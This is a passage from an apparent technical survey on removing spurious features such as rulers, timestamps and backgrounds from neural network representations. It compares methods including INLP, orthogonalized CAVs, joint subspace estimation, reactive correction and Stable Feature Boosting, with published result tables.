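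The reference model may also have learned another shortcut in place of the ruler, as in Khani and Liang's example. If it relies on ink marks, and these predict malignancy in the test set, its accuracy will be inflated and the correction will seem to have caused more collateral loss than it did. The developer should therefore also check the reference model's accuracy on images with and without other artifacts.

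A single reference model shows the accuracy that one design and one training procedure achieved with particular data, which is not necessarily the best possible without the shortcut. Training several references from different starting points and with different ways of balancing the data gives a range for the collateral loss. If the corrected model does worse than every reference by more than the sampling error, that is strong evidence of collateral loss. The audit is inconclusive if the corrected model falls within the references' range.

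### Concepts nobody labelled

Concept-level measures cover only the concepts on the list. Both *MANCE* and SAEBench acknowledge this limit. If a correction destroys a sign of melanoma that dermatologists have not named, every probe may still show that the labelled concepts survived.

Subgroup accuracy doesn't depend on the list of labelled concepts, because losing a useful sign affects the model's answers whether or not the sign has a label. If sensitivity falls below the reference model's while all the labelled concepts appear intact, the loss of an unlabelled concept is one possible cause. Dermatologists could then examine the lesions that the model recognised only before the correction and look for common features. They should also see a sample of unaffected lesions, without being told which are which, since people can find patterns in any small set of pictures.

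The method of Rane and colleagues could provide another warning that a correction has damaged valid signs. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into shares explained by each labelled concept and by the main-task label, plus an unexplained remainder. A large remainder may mean that the list lacks an important concept, or that the network represents a listed concept in a way that a linear method cannot capture. The main-task share can stand in for valid signs that nobody listed. If a correction reduced this share while the shares for the listed concepts held steady, it might have damaged such a sign. Rane and colleagues did not test their method for this purpose, and the main-task share could also fall for other reasons, such as the loss of an unlabelled shortcut.

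## Experiments where the correct outcome is known beforehand

On real data, an audit needs a reference model, which is never perfect. Researchers can avoid that problem by designing experiments whose correct outcome they already know. In one design, they apply a correction to a clean model, meaning one that never used the concept. The correction should change nothing, so any lost accuracy is damage. In the other design, they plant an artifact in the data, so they know which features are valid and can test the model with and without the artifact.

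### Why a probe uses task features

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) tested iterative null-space projection (INLP) on clean models. They also proved why the probes that guide its deletions tend to go wrong.

A probe will use task features if they make it more accurate. Kumar and colleagues proved that it can use them even when the concept features alone classify every training example correctly. They also assumed, in the probe's favour, that each activation divides neatly into concept features and task features. The probe can still give weight to the task features because training also affects its margin, the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example. When a linear boundary can separate the examples, logistic regression that is trained for long enough approaches the boundary with the largest margin.

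In this invented example, each activation consists of two numbers, one that responds only to rulers and one that responds only to signs of melanoma. Photographs with both, only a ruler, only signs of melanoma, or neither are equally common.

| Photograph | Ruler feature | Melanoma feature | Distance from boundary, ruler feature only | Distance from boundary, both features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
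| Benign, ruler | 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Malignant, no ruler | −3 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| Benign, no ruler | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |

A probe that uses only the ruler feature is always right and has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally is also always right, but its margin is 1.41, so training selects it.

The general proof tilts the clean probe slightly towards the task features. Let *w* be the clean probe's weights, *z*ₚ the concept features, *z*ₘ the task features, and *ε* a direction of length 1 among the task features. The tilted probe computes

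α(*w* · *z*ₚ) + ‖*w*‖√(1 − α²)(*ε* · *z*ₘ)

The tilted classifier's weights have the same total length as before, so a higher score means a greater distance from the boundary. At α = 0.99, the concept part shrinks by only 1%, while the relative weight of the task part rises from 0 to 0.14. If the task features point to the correct concept label for the examples nearest the boundary, those examples gain more distance than they lose. The other examples start farther away, so a small enough tilt does not bring any of them too close.

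The lemma therefore requires the task features to predict the concept only among the examples nearest the clean probe's boundary. If the concept has one feature, this condition is also necessary. In the table, rulers are equally common beside malignant and benign lesions, yet the probe still uses the melanoma feature. Here, a CAV computed as the difference between group means would point only along the ruler feature, but it too would tilt toward the melanoma feature if rulers were more common beside malignant lesions.

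The same argument applies to the main task. A classifier can adopt a shortcut even when the valid features are enough to classify every training example correctly.

### What INLP does to those features

INLP deletes the direction its probe used, including any task features in that direction. The next table continues the example with a frozen melanoma classifier that originally used only the melanoma feature.

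| Photograph | Melanoma score before | After one projection | After two projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign, ruler | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Malignant, no ruler | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Benign, no ruler | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the correction, rulers had no effect on the score. After one projection, a malignant lesion scores 0 with a ruler and 2 without one, so a ruler now counts as evidence against melanoma. The second probe uses the only remaining direction, and deleting that direction leaves no information in the representation.

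Kumar and colleagues prove that the first projection mixes concept and task features, and that later projections cannot undo this because a projection has no inverse. In an extreme case, which they consider very unlikely, the probe uses only task features, so the first projection damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. Each further projection shortens the activations as long as its probe finds a direction that earlier projections have not already removed, so enough projections can reduce the activations to zero.

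The theorem assumes neatly separated features, a frozen representation and probes with the largest possible margin. Kumar and colleagues therefore ran experiments that dropped the assumptions about features and margins.

### Tests on clean classifiers

Each clean classifier was trained only on examples with the same concept value. If no training sentence contains a negation word, for instance, the classifier cannot learn to use such words to predict the label.

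| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove | Training examples for the clean classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words such as "never" | No negation words |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Tweets by women |
| Twitter-AAE | Whether a tweet is positive | Author's race, estimated from wording and location | Tweets labelled as by white authors |
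| Synthetic text | Whether a text contains number words | Length of the text | Texts of one length |

For the three real datasets, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on the main task, then froze the model and the classifier. They trained INLP's probes on data in which the concept and the task label matched in a chosen share of examples, where 50% means no correlation.

INLP should have had no effect. On MultiNLI, it reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% under the same conditions. On the synthetic text, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as random guessing, even when the concept and the label were uncorrelated. The stronger the correlation, the fewer projections it took to destroy the task information.

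Developers often stop INLP once main-task accuracy starts to fall. Kumar and colleagues could test this rule on the synthetic text because they could change a text's length by adding or removing the filler word "pad" and measure how the prediction changed. With 80% of labels matching, accuracy began to fall around the seventh projection. By then, changing the length shifted the predicted probability by about 25%, more than before the correction. Stopping there therefore left a classifier that relied more on length than the original did, as the theorem's mixing result predicts.

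A classifier gains nothing in training by using a concept that is constant in its training data, but it may still use that concept. RoBERTa had already learned about negation from ordinary text, and the classifier might have picked up some of this. A slight reliance on negation could explain a small change after the correction, but not a fall to random guessing.

Kumar and colleagues conjecture that every probe-based removal method will fail in similar ways. The conjecture does not directly cover LEACE or SPLICE, which do not train a probe but can still delete task information.

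### A score for reliance on the concept

Researchers can seldom edit a concept as easily as the length of a synthetic text. For real data, Kumar and colleagues defined a spuriousness score that uses only subgroup accuracy. It covers the minority subgroups, in which the concept points to the wrong label, such as contradictions without negation words and non-contradictions with them. The score of a classifier *f* is

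ψ(*f*) = |1 − *A*(*f*)/*A**|

where *A*(*f*) is its accuracy on the minority subgroups and *A** is the accuracy of a clean classifier on the same examples. If a clean classifier reaches 80% and the tested one 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score had a correlation of 0.83 with the direct measurement from editing the length.

The clean classifier serves as a reference model, but the score does not distinguish reliance on the concept from lost task information. A classifier that guesses at random would get 50% of the minority examples right and score 0.375, even though it does not use the concept. The score also excludes the majority subgroups, so it can miss damage there.

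Kumar and colleagues used the score to test adversarial removal, which trains the main network together with a probe and adjusts the network to make the probe fail. On MultiNLI, this reduced reliance on negation compared with ordinary training but did not eliminate it. When they applied adversarial removal to a clean classifier, the score started low and then rose, so the method had introduced the kind of reliance it was meant to remove.

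They recommend a simple check based on these experiments: a removal method should never make a clean classifier use the concept.

### How amnesic probing misreads the damage

In amnesic probing, researchers remove a concept from a model and take a fall in main-task accuracy as evidence that the model used the concept. Kumar and colleagues' clean classifiers had not learned to use the concept, but their accuracy still collapsed after INLP, so amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion for all of them.

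The control with random deletions catches some of these errors. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found that INLP failed it for detailed parts of speech as well as for dependency labels, with accuracy of 14.6% after INLP and 4.9% after random deletions. INLP did more damage than random deletions only for broad parts of speech, where accuracy was 73.0% after INLP and 90.2% after random deletions.

Random deletions are a less useful control if the concept is correlated with the task. INLP's probes then pick up task features, so INLP will probably do more harm than random deletions even to a clean model, and the comparison would wrongly suggest that the model used the concept. Restoring the concept label is a better test for this error. If INLP has removed information about a sentence's meaning, knowing whether the sentence contains a negation word does not replace it, provided that negation and contradiction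 are uncorrelated in the data used for retraining and testing.

### A planted timestamp

Erogullari and colleagues used the other design to test their penalty on overlapping CAVs. They trained a VGG16 image network to recognise blond hair in CelebA portraits, after adding a timestamp to 40% of the "blonde" images and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box of varying size to 50% of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without, so that the two artifacts were correlated.

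Their ordinary CAVs come from a method that fits each concept separately. For a concept with labels *t* (1 if present, −1 if absent), it finds the vector *w* and offset *b* that minimise

‖*Z* − *t* *w*ᵀ − *b*‖²

where each row of *Z* is one image's activation. The solution points along the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. The new method fits all the CAVs together, and it adds a penalty to the sum of these terms:

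α‖*C* *C*ᵀ − *I*‖²

Each row of *C* is one CAV, so *C* *C*ᵀ contains the cosine similarities between all pairs. The penalty is zero when every pair is at a right angle. Another weight, β, can make the penalty stricter for chosen pairs. For the timestamp experiment, Erogullari and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 100, and included the 40 original CelebA attributes plus the timestamp and the box.

They then deleted the timestamp's CAV with P-ClArC and tested the network on two sets of portraits. The clean set contained no artifacts, so a drop in accuracy there indicated collateral loss. The attacked set had a timestamp on every portrait, to show whether the network still relied on it.

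| Network | Clean portraits | Portraits with a timestamp |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | Good | Poor |
| Corrected with ordinary CAV | Much worse | Slightly better than uncorrected |
| Corrected with orthogonalized CAV | Good | Good |

Hair colour is a likelier cause of the damage from the ordinary CAV than the white box, which probably explains little of it because the clean portraits contained no boxes. A blond portrait was 80 times as likely to have a timestamp as any other, so the average activation with a timestamp also contained a strong signal for blond hair. The ordinary CAV included that signal, so deleting the CAV removed information that the network needed. The penalty protected this information by pushing the timestamp's CAV away from the one for blond hair.

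Unlike a correction that achieves linear guardedness, the orthogonalized correction leaves the part of the difference in means that is due to hair colour, so a probe could still use hair colour to predict which training images had a timestamp. That is acceptable here because the aim was to stop the network from using the timestamp, and any network that recognises blond hair will carry information correlated with the timestamp.

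### How planted artifacts differ from real ones

The timestamp is designed to carry no legitimate signal, so the best correction removes it entirely. Removing a real ruler in the same way would also remove the scale of the image. A method could therefore pass the timestamp test perfectly and still discard valid information about a lesion's size. Researchers could test for this by planting scale bars that match each lesion's true size, because they could then calculate how much accuracy the bars should add.

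The link between the artifact and the valid features is also simpler in these experiments than in a clinic. Nothing in the design made blond portraits with a timestamp differ in any other way from those without one, so the timestamp was linked to valid features almost entirely through the label. In a clinic, malignant lesions photographed with rulers may also have more irregular pigment than those photographed without. A correction that compares images only within each class would separate the timestamp from the hair, but it would still confound the ruler with the pigment.

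Erogullari and colleagues planted a correlation between two valid concepts in FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds. In 70% of the images, each type of beak came with a particular type of tail. The penalty made the CAVs almost exactly perpendicular here too, and they still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. But the removal test used only the portraits, so it is unclear whether deleting a beak would have left the matching tail intact.

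### When two concepts share evidence

Forcing CAVs to be orthogonal is reasonable if they overlap only because the concepts occur together in the data, but harder to justify if the concepts share visible evidence. For example, heavy makeup usually includes lipstick, and gray hair is evidence of age. A direction for "young" that is orthogonal to the one for "gray hair" cannot use that evidence in the same way.

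The CelebA results are consistent with this concern. Erogullari and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well each CAV separated images with and without its concept. During orthogonalization, AUROC fell most for "young", rose most for "pale skin", and hardly changed for "black hair". It rose for some attributes and fell for others, both among those associated with men and among those associated with women. The average AUROC often rose at first and then settled slightly below its starting point, but it fell sharply when the researchers increased α far beyond 1, because the vectors became orthogonal without representing their concepts well. Shared evidence is a plausible reason that "young" lost the most, but these results do not establish the cause.

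When correcting a model, it matters what happens to the part that a shortcut shares with a relevant feature. Suppose adding a ruler to a photograph moves its activation along a direction *r*, and the network represents irregular pigment along *p*. Both are unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6, perhaps because the network responds to thin dark lines in both rulers and irregular pigment. A developer could delete all of *r* or only the part orthogonal to *p*.

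| Deleted direction | Pigment signal that remains | Ruler's remaining effect on the pigment reading |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler's true direction, *r* | 64% | None |
| The part of *r* orthogonal to *p* | 100% | 0.6 per ruler |

Deleting *r* removes the ruler's effect but causes collateral loss. Deleting only the orthogonal part protects the pigment signal, but the network still represents a lesion as more irregular when a ruler is present. Orthogonalization therefore replaces one error with another. The timestamp results suggest that such errors were small for an artifact with a distinctive appearance, but they could be larger for one that resembles a valid feature.

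The penalty also protects only labelled concepts. If hair colour had not been among the 40 attributes, it could have stayed in the timestamp's CAV.

### Estimating the concept and the task together

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2024), Holstege, Wouters and colleagues used the main-task label to decide what to protect. In principle, this also protects valid signs that nobody has labelled. Holstege and Wouters developed SPLICE with the same aim a year later.

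Joint subspace estimation (JSE) trains two logistic regressions at once, one for the concept and one for the main task, and requires their directions to be at right angles. A single pair of directions may still mix the concept with the task, so JSE repeats this in two loops. The inner loop sets aside each task direction it finds and fits both regressions again, until it finds no more. What remains should contain little task information, so the concept direction found there should be less mixed with the task. The outer loop deletes that concept direction from the original activations and starts again.

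JSE deletes a direction only if it passes two statistical tests. The direction must predict the concept better than always guessing the concept's more common value, and better than it predicts the main task. INLP already used a version of the first test. The second test is new and would stop INLP from deleting directions that mostly contain task features.

Holstege and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird pictures combined with land or water backgrounds. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 network on images in which 90% of the backgrounds matched the type of bird, applied each correction to its last layer, and refitted the classifier. In the test images, the background was unrelated to the bird. Each column of the table gives accuracy for the two types of bird in the same order. The model in the top row can serve as a reference.

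| Training and correction | Matching background | Non-matching background |
|---|---|---|
| No correlation, no correction | 90.1%, 89.1% | 88.9%, 91.7% |
| 90% matching, no correction | 98.4%, 92.0% | 77.5%, 72.9% |
| 90% matching, INLP | 71.8%, 79.7% | 89.8%, 92.7% |
| 90% matching, LEACE | 61.1%, 78.6% | 91.1%, 95.4% |
| 90% matching, JSE | 91.9%, 88.8% | 89.6%, 89.6% |

JSE came close to the reference in all four subgroups. After INLP and LEACE, the classifier did worst on images where the background matched the bird, which had been the most common in training. A water background now made it less likely to predict a waterbird. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the cause is the mixing that Kumar and colleagues described. The chest X-rays showed a similar reversal after LEACE, and collapsed lungs with a tube became the hardest to detect.

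These figures also show that the spuriousness score can miss a loss of accuracy on matching backgrounds, because it uses only the non-matching ones. With the reference model as the clean classifier and both types of bird weighted equally, LEACE scores only 0.03, even though its accuracy in one of the matching subgroups is 29 points below the reference.

JSE did less well on other data. The next table gives accuracy in the worst subgroup. In CelebA, the task was to recognise blond hair and the concept was the person's sex. In MultiNLI, the concept was whether the second sentence ended in "!!". The artificial activations had 20 dimensions, with one feature for the concept and another for the task. For the artificial data, the last four columns refer to a correlation of 0.9 between these two features, not to 90% matching labels.

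| Data | No correlation, no correction | Correlated, no correction | INLP | LEACE | JSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial activations | 81.9% | 68.4% | 47.1% | 51.0% | 80.3% |
| Waterbirds | 87.3% | 72.4% | 71.8% | 61.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 81.3% | 55.3% | 57.4% | 59.6% | 74.4% |
| MultiNLI | 81.5% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 67.6% | 63.4% |

On the artificial activations, more training data made INLP worse because its probes became better at detecting that the task feature predicted the concept. JSE, by contrast, could not reliably distinguish the two features when there were few examples and the correlation was strong.

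Like orthogonalized CAVs, JSE assumes that the concept and task directions are at right angles. Holstege and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by setting the true directions 75° apart. JSE then removed a little of the task signal and failed to remove a little of the concept. It still outperformed the other methods, which removed part of the task direction even when the two features were uncorrelated.

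Incomplete removal was a larger problem on MultiNLI. After JSE, accuracy was 93.9% and 88.2% in the two subgroups where "!!" pointed to the right answer, but 74.0% and 63.4% in the two where it pointed to the wrong one, so the classifier was still using the punctuation. LEACE produced the opposite pattern, with 69.4% and 68.1% in the first two subgroups and 91.8% and 90.2% in the other two. Average accuracy was almost the same, 79.9% for JSE and 79.8% for LEACE. Holstege and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning had made the concept and the task overlap in BERT's activations.

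They also repeated Kumar and colleagues' clean-model test on MultiNLI, with a BERT model that had never seen "!!" during fine-tuning. JSE was the only method that did not reduce the model's accuracy. The others reduced it more as the correlation in their training data increased. But a correction that did nothing would also pass this test, and JSE left much of the shortcut in place when the model did use "!!", so part of its success on the clean model may come from removing too little.

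## Experiments that suppress a concept only where it misleads

The corrections described so far change every image in the same way, even when the feature they remove misleads the model only for some classes, as with hurdles, or only at some clinics, as with rulers. Some researchers have therefore built corrections that vary by case. These can preserve valid features, but only if the model has information about when a feature is misleading.

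### Reactive correction

Bareeva and colleagues apply P-ClArC, the projection that gives every image the same value along an artifact's CAV, only to images that meet a condition. The network first processes the image as usual, and a rule then determines which artifacts to remove. If there are none, the network keeps its original answer. Otherwise, the projection removes those artifacts' CAVs from the activation, and the later layers compute a new answer.

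Bareeva and colleagues tested two conditions for applying the correction, separately and combined. Under the class condition, the correction removes an artifact only if the network's first answer is a class that the artifact accompanied in training. It would delete "hurdle" when the network answers "horse" and do nothing when it answers "zebra". However, if the network mistook a zebra behind a hurdle for a horse, the correction would also delete the stripes that might have corrected the answer. The artifact condition uses a linear classifier for each artifact, trained on the same activations, to detect whether the artifact is present. They also suggest letting an expert trigger the correction, or triggering it when a heatmap shows that the artifact influenced the answer, but they did not test these options.

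The main test used ISIC2019, whose photographs cover eight diagnoses. The artifacts were plasters, skin markers and light reflections, and each accompanied certain benign diagnoses. The table gives percent accuracy on clean photographs, photographs with naturally occurring artifacts, and photographs with a pasted-on reflection.

| Network | Photographs | No correction | Correct everywhere | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
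|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Natural artifact | 83.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Pasted reflection | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| ResNet18 | Clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet18 | Natural artifact | 80.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 80.4 |
| ResNet18 | Pasted reflection | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
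| VGG16 | Clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16 | Natural artifact | 78.6 | 76.8 | 78.6 | 82.1 | 83.9 |
| VGG16 | Pasted reflection | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |

Correcting everywhere cut EfficientNet's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 82.0% to 8.5% on clean photographs. A network that gave every photograph the same diagnosis and was right 51.5% of the time would also have an average F1 score of 8.5% over eight diagnoses. The correction therefore seems to have left the network unable to tell lesions apart.

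With both conditions, the networks kept nearly all of their clean accuracy, mostly because the correction left clean photographs alone. If the artifact detectors had wrongly flagged a random 5% of clean photographs, and the correction had harmed accuracy on those as much as it did when applied everywhere, EfficientNet's accuracy would have fallen from 85.3% to about 83.6%, close to the observed 83.5%. High clean accuracy is therefore no evidence that the projection spares valid features, and the uncorrected networks score even higher on clean photographs.

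The photographs that the correction changes are a better test. On those with natural artifacts, EfficientNet's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.9% with both conditions. These percentages fit a set of 56 photographs, which would mean that correct answers fell from 47 to 33. McNemar's test would give a p-value of at most 0.02 for such a fall, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Part of the lost accuracy may have come from the shortcut, since the artifacts predicted the diagnosis, but there was no reference model to measure how much. The other networks lost no accuracy on these photographs.

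Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that the projection can still damage valid concepts in the images it corrects. If the shortcut is a ruler, those images would show the lesions that worried a clinician enough to measure them.

### When the detector misses the artifact

Accuracy on photographs with a pasted reflection indicates how much the networks still relied on the artifact. Without correction, VGG16 classified 79.5% of clean photographs correctly, but 20.1% of those with a pasted reflection. Correcting everywhere raised accuracy on the pasted reflections to 56.8%, while correcting only under the artifact condition raised it to 27.6%. The detector had been right on 93.4% of held-out examples, but it probably missed many of the pasted reflections. In ResNet18, using both conditions recovered almost none of the lost accuracy.

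Reliance on natural artifacts also fell only slightly. The share of EfficientNet's heatmaps that lay on the artifact fell from 11.2% to 9.5% with both conditions, and ResNet18's fell from 9.1% to 8.6%.

A detector can also easily mistake some clean photographs for ones with a reflection. In ResNet18, some clean photographs with pale skin or white patches strongly activated the direction for reflections, and these pale areas may be relevant to the diagnosis.

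*Artifact removal improves electrodermal waveforms but not downstream classification* (2026) found a similar problem in cleaning skin-conductance recordings. One method corrected only the samples that a model classified as artifacts, a quarter of the total. Peak-detection software was still less accurate on the corrected signal than on the raw recording.

### Planted objects in synthetic birds

Bareeva and colleagues also trained networks on ten classes of synthetic birds from FunnyBirds. They added between one and ten kinds of background object as shortcuts to half of the training images of class 0. Suppressing all ten shortcuts in ResNet18 on every image cut its accuracy on clean birds from 93.3% to 3.6%, well below the 10% expected from guessing. Its F1 score of 0.7% is what we would expect if it assigned every bird to class 0. That would also explain its 100% accuracy on birds with planted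 objects, which all belonged to class 0.

With both conditions, ResNet18's clean accuracy returned to 93.3%. EfficientNet's clean accuracy was 83.4%, down from 86.6% before any correction, but its accuracy on birds with planted objects fell from 97.0% to 1.5%. In EfficientNet, the artifacts' CAVs overlapped strongly with the directions for whole classes, with cosines of up to 0.90, so the correction probably removed much of what identified the birds along with the shortcut.

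Another experiment used two classes of birds and planted a backdoor, a feature that forces a particular answer. A third of the class 0 training images contained a green box and had the label "class 1", so the networks learned to answer "class 1" whenever they detected the box. The table gives accuracy in percent on correctly labelled test images.

| Network | Birds | No correction | Correct everywhere | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both conditions |
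|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Clean | 98.8 | 40.1 | 40.1 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| ResNet18 | Green box | 12.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| VGG16 | Clean | 98.8 | 59.9 | 98.8 | 95.2 | 98.8 |
| VGG16 | Green box | 27.3 | 0.0 | 27.3 | 3.0 | 27.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Clean | 99.4 | 91.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Green box | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |

The method worked well in ResNet18 when it used the artifact detector. In VGG16 and EfficientNet, using both conditions preserved clean accuracy but left the backdoor in place. The results for VGG16 suggest why. Correcting everywhere made the network answer "class 1" for every bird. The class condition triggers only when the network has already answered "class 1", so the correction could not change any answers. The share of the heatmap on the box still fell from 22.7% to 11.3%, so a developer who looked only at heatmaps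 would have believed that the correction had worked.

### Later tests and graded corrections

Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested reactive correction again with a ResNet50 network and planted artifacts. Compared with correcting everywhere, it raised clean accuracy from 82% to 87% on ISIC2019 skin images, from 83% to 97% on images of the digestive tract, and from 72% to 81% on chest X-rays. When they added the artifact to test images of every class, the reactive version scored 60%, 92% and 76%, so the artifact still lowered accuracy on the skin images by 27 points. Fine-tuning the network with a penalty on its use of the artifact's direction gave similar clean accuracy (86%, 97% and 82%) and did not require a detector when the model was in use.

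Overlapping teams at one institute, Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, ran both evaluations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) covered related corrections but left out the reactive version because it was too recent.

Other methods vary the strength of the correction. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes suppressing a neuron strongly when its value is typical of the unwanted concept alone, and weakly when other concepts produce similar values. This could preserve valid features even in images that contain the artifact, but it suppresses the artifact less where the two produce similar values.

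*Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (Hakemi, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that lets the developer choose how far to reduce a feature's influence. They point out that the sea behind a bird can help a model recognise a seagull, so removing its influence completely may be a mistake. The method changes the weight of the network connection that contributes most to the feature's effect. This edit applies to every image, so it can suit the average case but cannot treat a seagull at sea differently from one in a car park.

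### Contextual reliability

The same feature can be useful in one context and misleading in another, so detecting it isn't enough to decide whether to ignore it. *Contextual Reliability* (Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car responding to a car that brakes in the next lane. At a pedestrian crossing, the braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian hidden from view, and a model that always ignores the next lane could hit them. Elsewhere, the other driver may just be turning, and a model that always copies the next lane could brake for no reason. It could also follow another car through a red light.

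In Explicit Non-spurious feature Prediction (ENP), people first mark which features are valid in a small share of the training examples. A feature predictor learns from these marks to identify the valid features in any input. The main model then trains on all the examples, with the features that the predictor classifies as invalid deleted or replaced by random values. Inputs are treated the same way when the model is in use.

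They analysed a simple case with a common context and a rare one. One feature is valid in both contexts, while another is valid in the common context but misleading in the rare one. Ordinary training relies so heavily on the second feature that the model does worse than chance in the rare context. A model that must use the same features in both contexts cannot use the second feature, so it loses accuracy in the common context. Training a separate model for each context avoids both problems, but the model for the rare context has few examples. If the common context makes up a share *p* of the data, the upper bound on the rare-context model's error is larger than the bound for ENP by a factor of order 1/√(1 − *p*), or about 5 when *p* is 96%. ENP does better because it learns the shared feature from both contexts.

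In this analysis, the lower bound on ENP's accuracy is the product of two terms, one for how well its feature predictor works and one for how well the main model works with the features it receives. If the first term is 0.9, the bound cannot exceed 90%, however good the main model is.

One experiment used a version of Waterbirds in which 5% of the birds were blurred and cropped. The background is misleading when the bird is clear but useful when the bird is hard to see. The table gives accuracy in the worst subgroup, with subgroups defined partly by whether the bird is clear.

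| Method | Context information used in training | Accuracy in worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 67% |
| Minimising the worst subgroup's loss | None | 60% |
| The same, with subgroups split by context | All examples | 73% |
| ENP | 10% of examples | 72.8% |

The usual remedy for a misleading background lowered performance on the worst subgroup by 7 points compared with ordinary training. ENP avoided that loss and matched the method that needed ten times as many labels.

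In a driving simulation, a model learned to imitate an expert steering a car up a hill. Ghosal and colleagues added noise to the car's measured velocity in some places, where the previous action could reveal which way the car was moving. On average, a model that never received the previous action scored −170.4, one that always received it scored −194, and ENP scored −139.5 (higher is better). Here too, people would have had to mark the valid features in only 10% of the training data.

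Another test of ENP used real traffic recordings from Waymo, where the task was to predict a vehicle's path. Human annotators had marked which other road users were irrelevant. When all of these were deleted from the test scenes, ENP reduced the average prediction error from 0.817 to 0.774. This test favours ENP, because it had trained on scenes with similar deletions. Its feature predictor was correct about 84.9% of the time. If it wrongly classified a braking car as irrelevant, the main model would lose evidence that the method was meant to preserve.

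Some later methods let the user provide the context. *Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification* (2024) trains language models to use or ignore a feature named in an instruction. This requires training data in which the spurious feature is unrelated to the true label. *FiLoRA* (2026) uses instructions to control which parts of a model are active. Some of its training labels approximate the answers of a model that relies on only a few features, and the paper cautions that models may follow such instructions imperfectly. Both methods require the user to know which features are valid for the input.

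### Stable and unstable features

A feature's usefulness can also vary from place to place, as with rulers at different clinics. In *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023) propose relearning how to use such features in each new place, without new labels. They call a feature stable if its relationship to the label is the same everywhere, and unstable if that relationship varies.

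Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first trains a predictor that uses only stable features, with data from several places. In a new place, this predictor assigns provisional labels to unlabelled examples, and a second classifier learns to predict those labels from the unstable features. The method corrects the second classifier for errors in the provisional labels, then combines the two predictions:

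logit P(*Y* = 1 | *X*ₛ, *X*ᵤ) = logit P(*Y* = 1 | *X*ₛ) + logit P(*Y* = 1 | *X*ᵤ) − logit P(*Y* = 1)

Here *X*ₛ and *X*ᵤ are the stable and unstable features, and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The last term is the overall frequency of the class. Both predictions include this frequency, so the formula subtracts it once to avoid counting it twice.

At the invented clinic from the earlier theory section, the odds of malignancy are 1 to 4 overall, and 1 to 2 given either a ruler alone or the suspicious appearance (the stable feature) alone. Adding logits multiplies odds, so the combined odds are ½ × ½ ÷ ¼ = 1, or a probability of 50%, which is correct for that clinic. Without dividing by the overall odds, the result would be 20%, as if neither sign had raised the risk.

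The correction for errors in the provisional labels is

P(*Y* = 1 | *X*ᵤ) = (P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *X*ᵤ) + ε₀ − 1) / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

where *Ŷ* is the provisional label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the shares of benign and malignant lesions that receive the right one. The method can estimate both shares from the stable predictor's own probabilities, provided these are accurate. At the clinic, the stable predictor gives a 33% chance of malignancy to lesions with the appearance and 12.5% to the others. If it draws the provisional labels at random with these probabilities, ε₀ is 0.8125 and ε₁ is 0.25. It then labels 20.8% of lesions with a ruler as malignant, and 19.5% of those without. The formula converts these figures to the true values, 33% and 12.5%.

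At a clinic that lays a ruler beside every lesion, the same calculation gives 20% for the ruler, which is the overall frequency, so the ruler correctly cancels out of the combined prediction. However, the denominator here is only 0.0625, so the formula multiplies any sampling error in the provisional labels by 16. A weak stable predictor therefore needs a lot of unlabelled data, and one that does no better than chance makes the denominator zero.

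Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on coloured digits, where the model had to tell 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so shape alone could give at most about 75% accuracy. Colour was more informative, but its relationship to the label changed in the test set.

| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.9% |
| Trained on grey digits | 72.1% |
| Stable features only | 70.6% |
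| Stable Feature Boosting | 88.1% |
| Trained on labelled data from the test setting | 89.9% |

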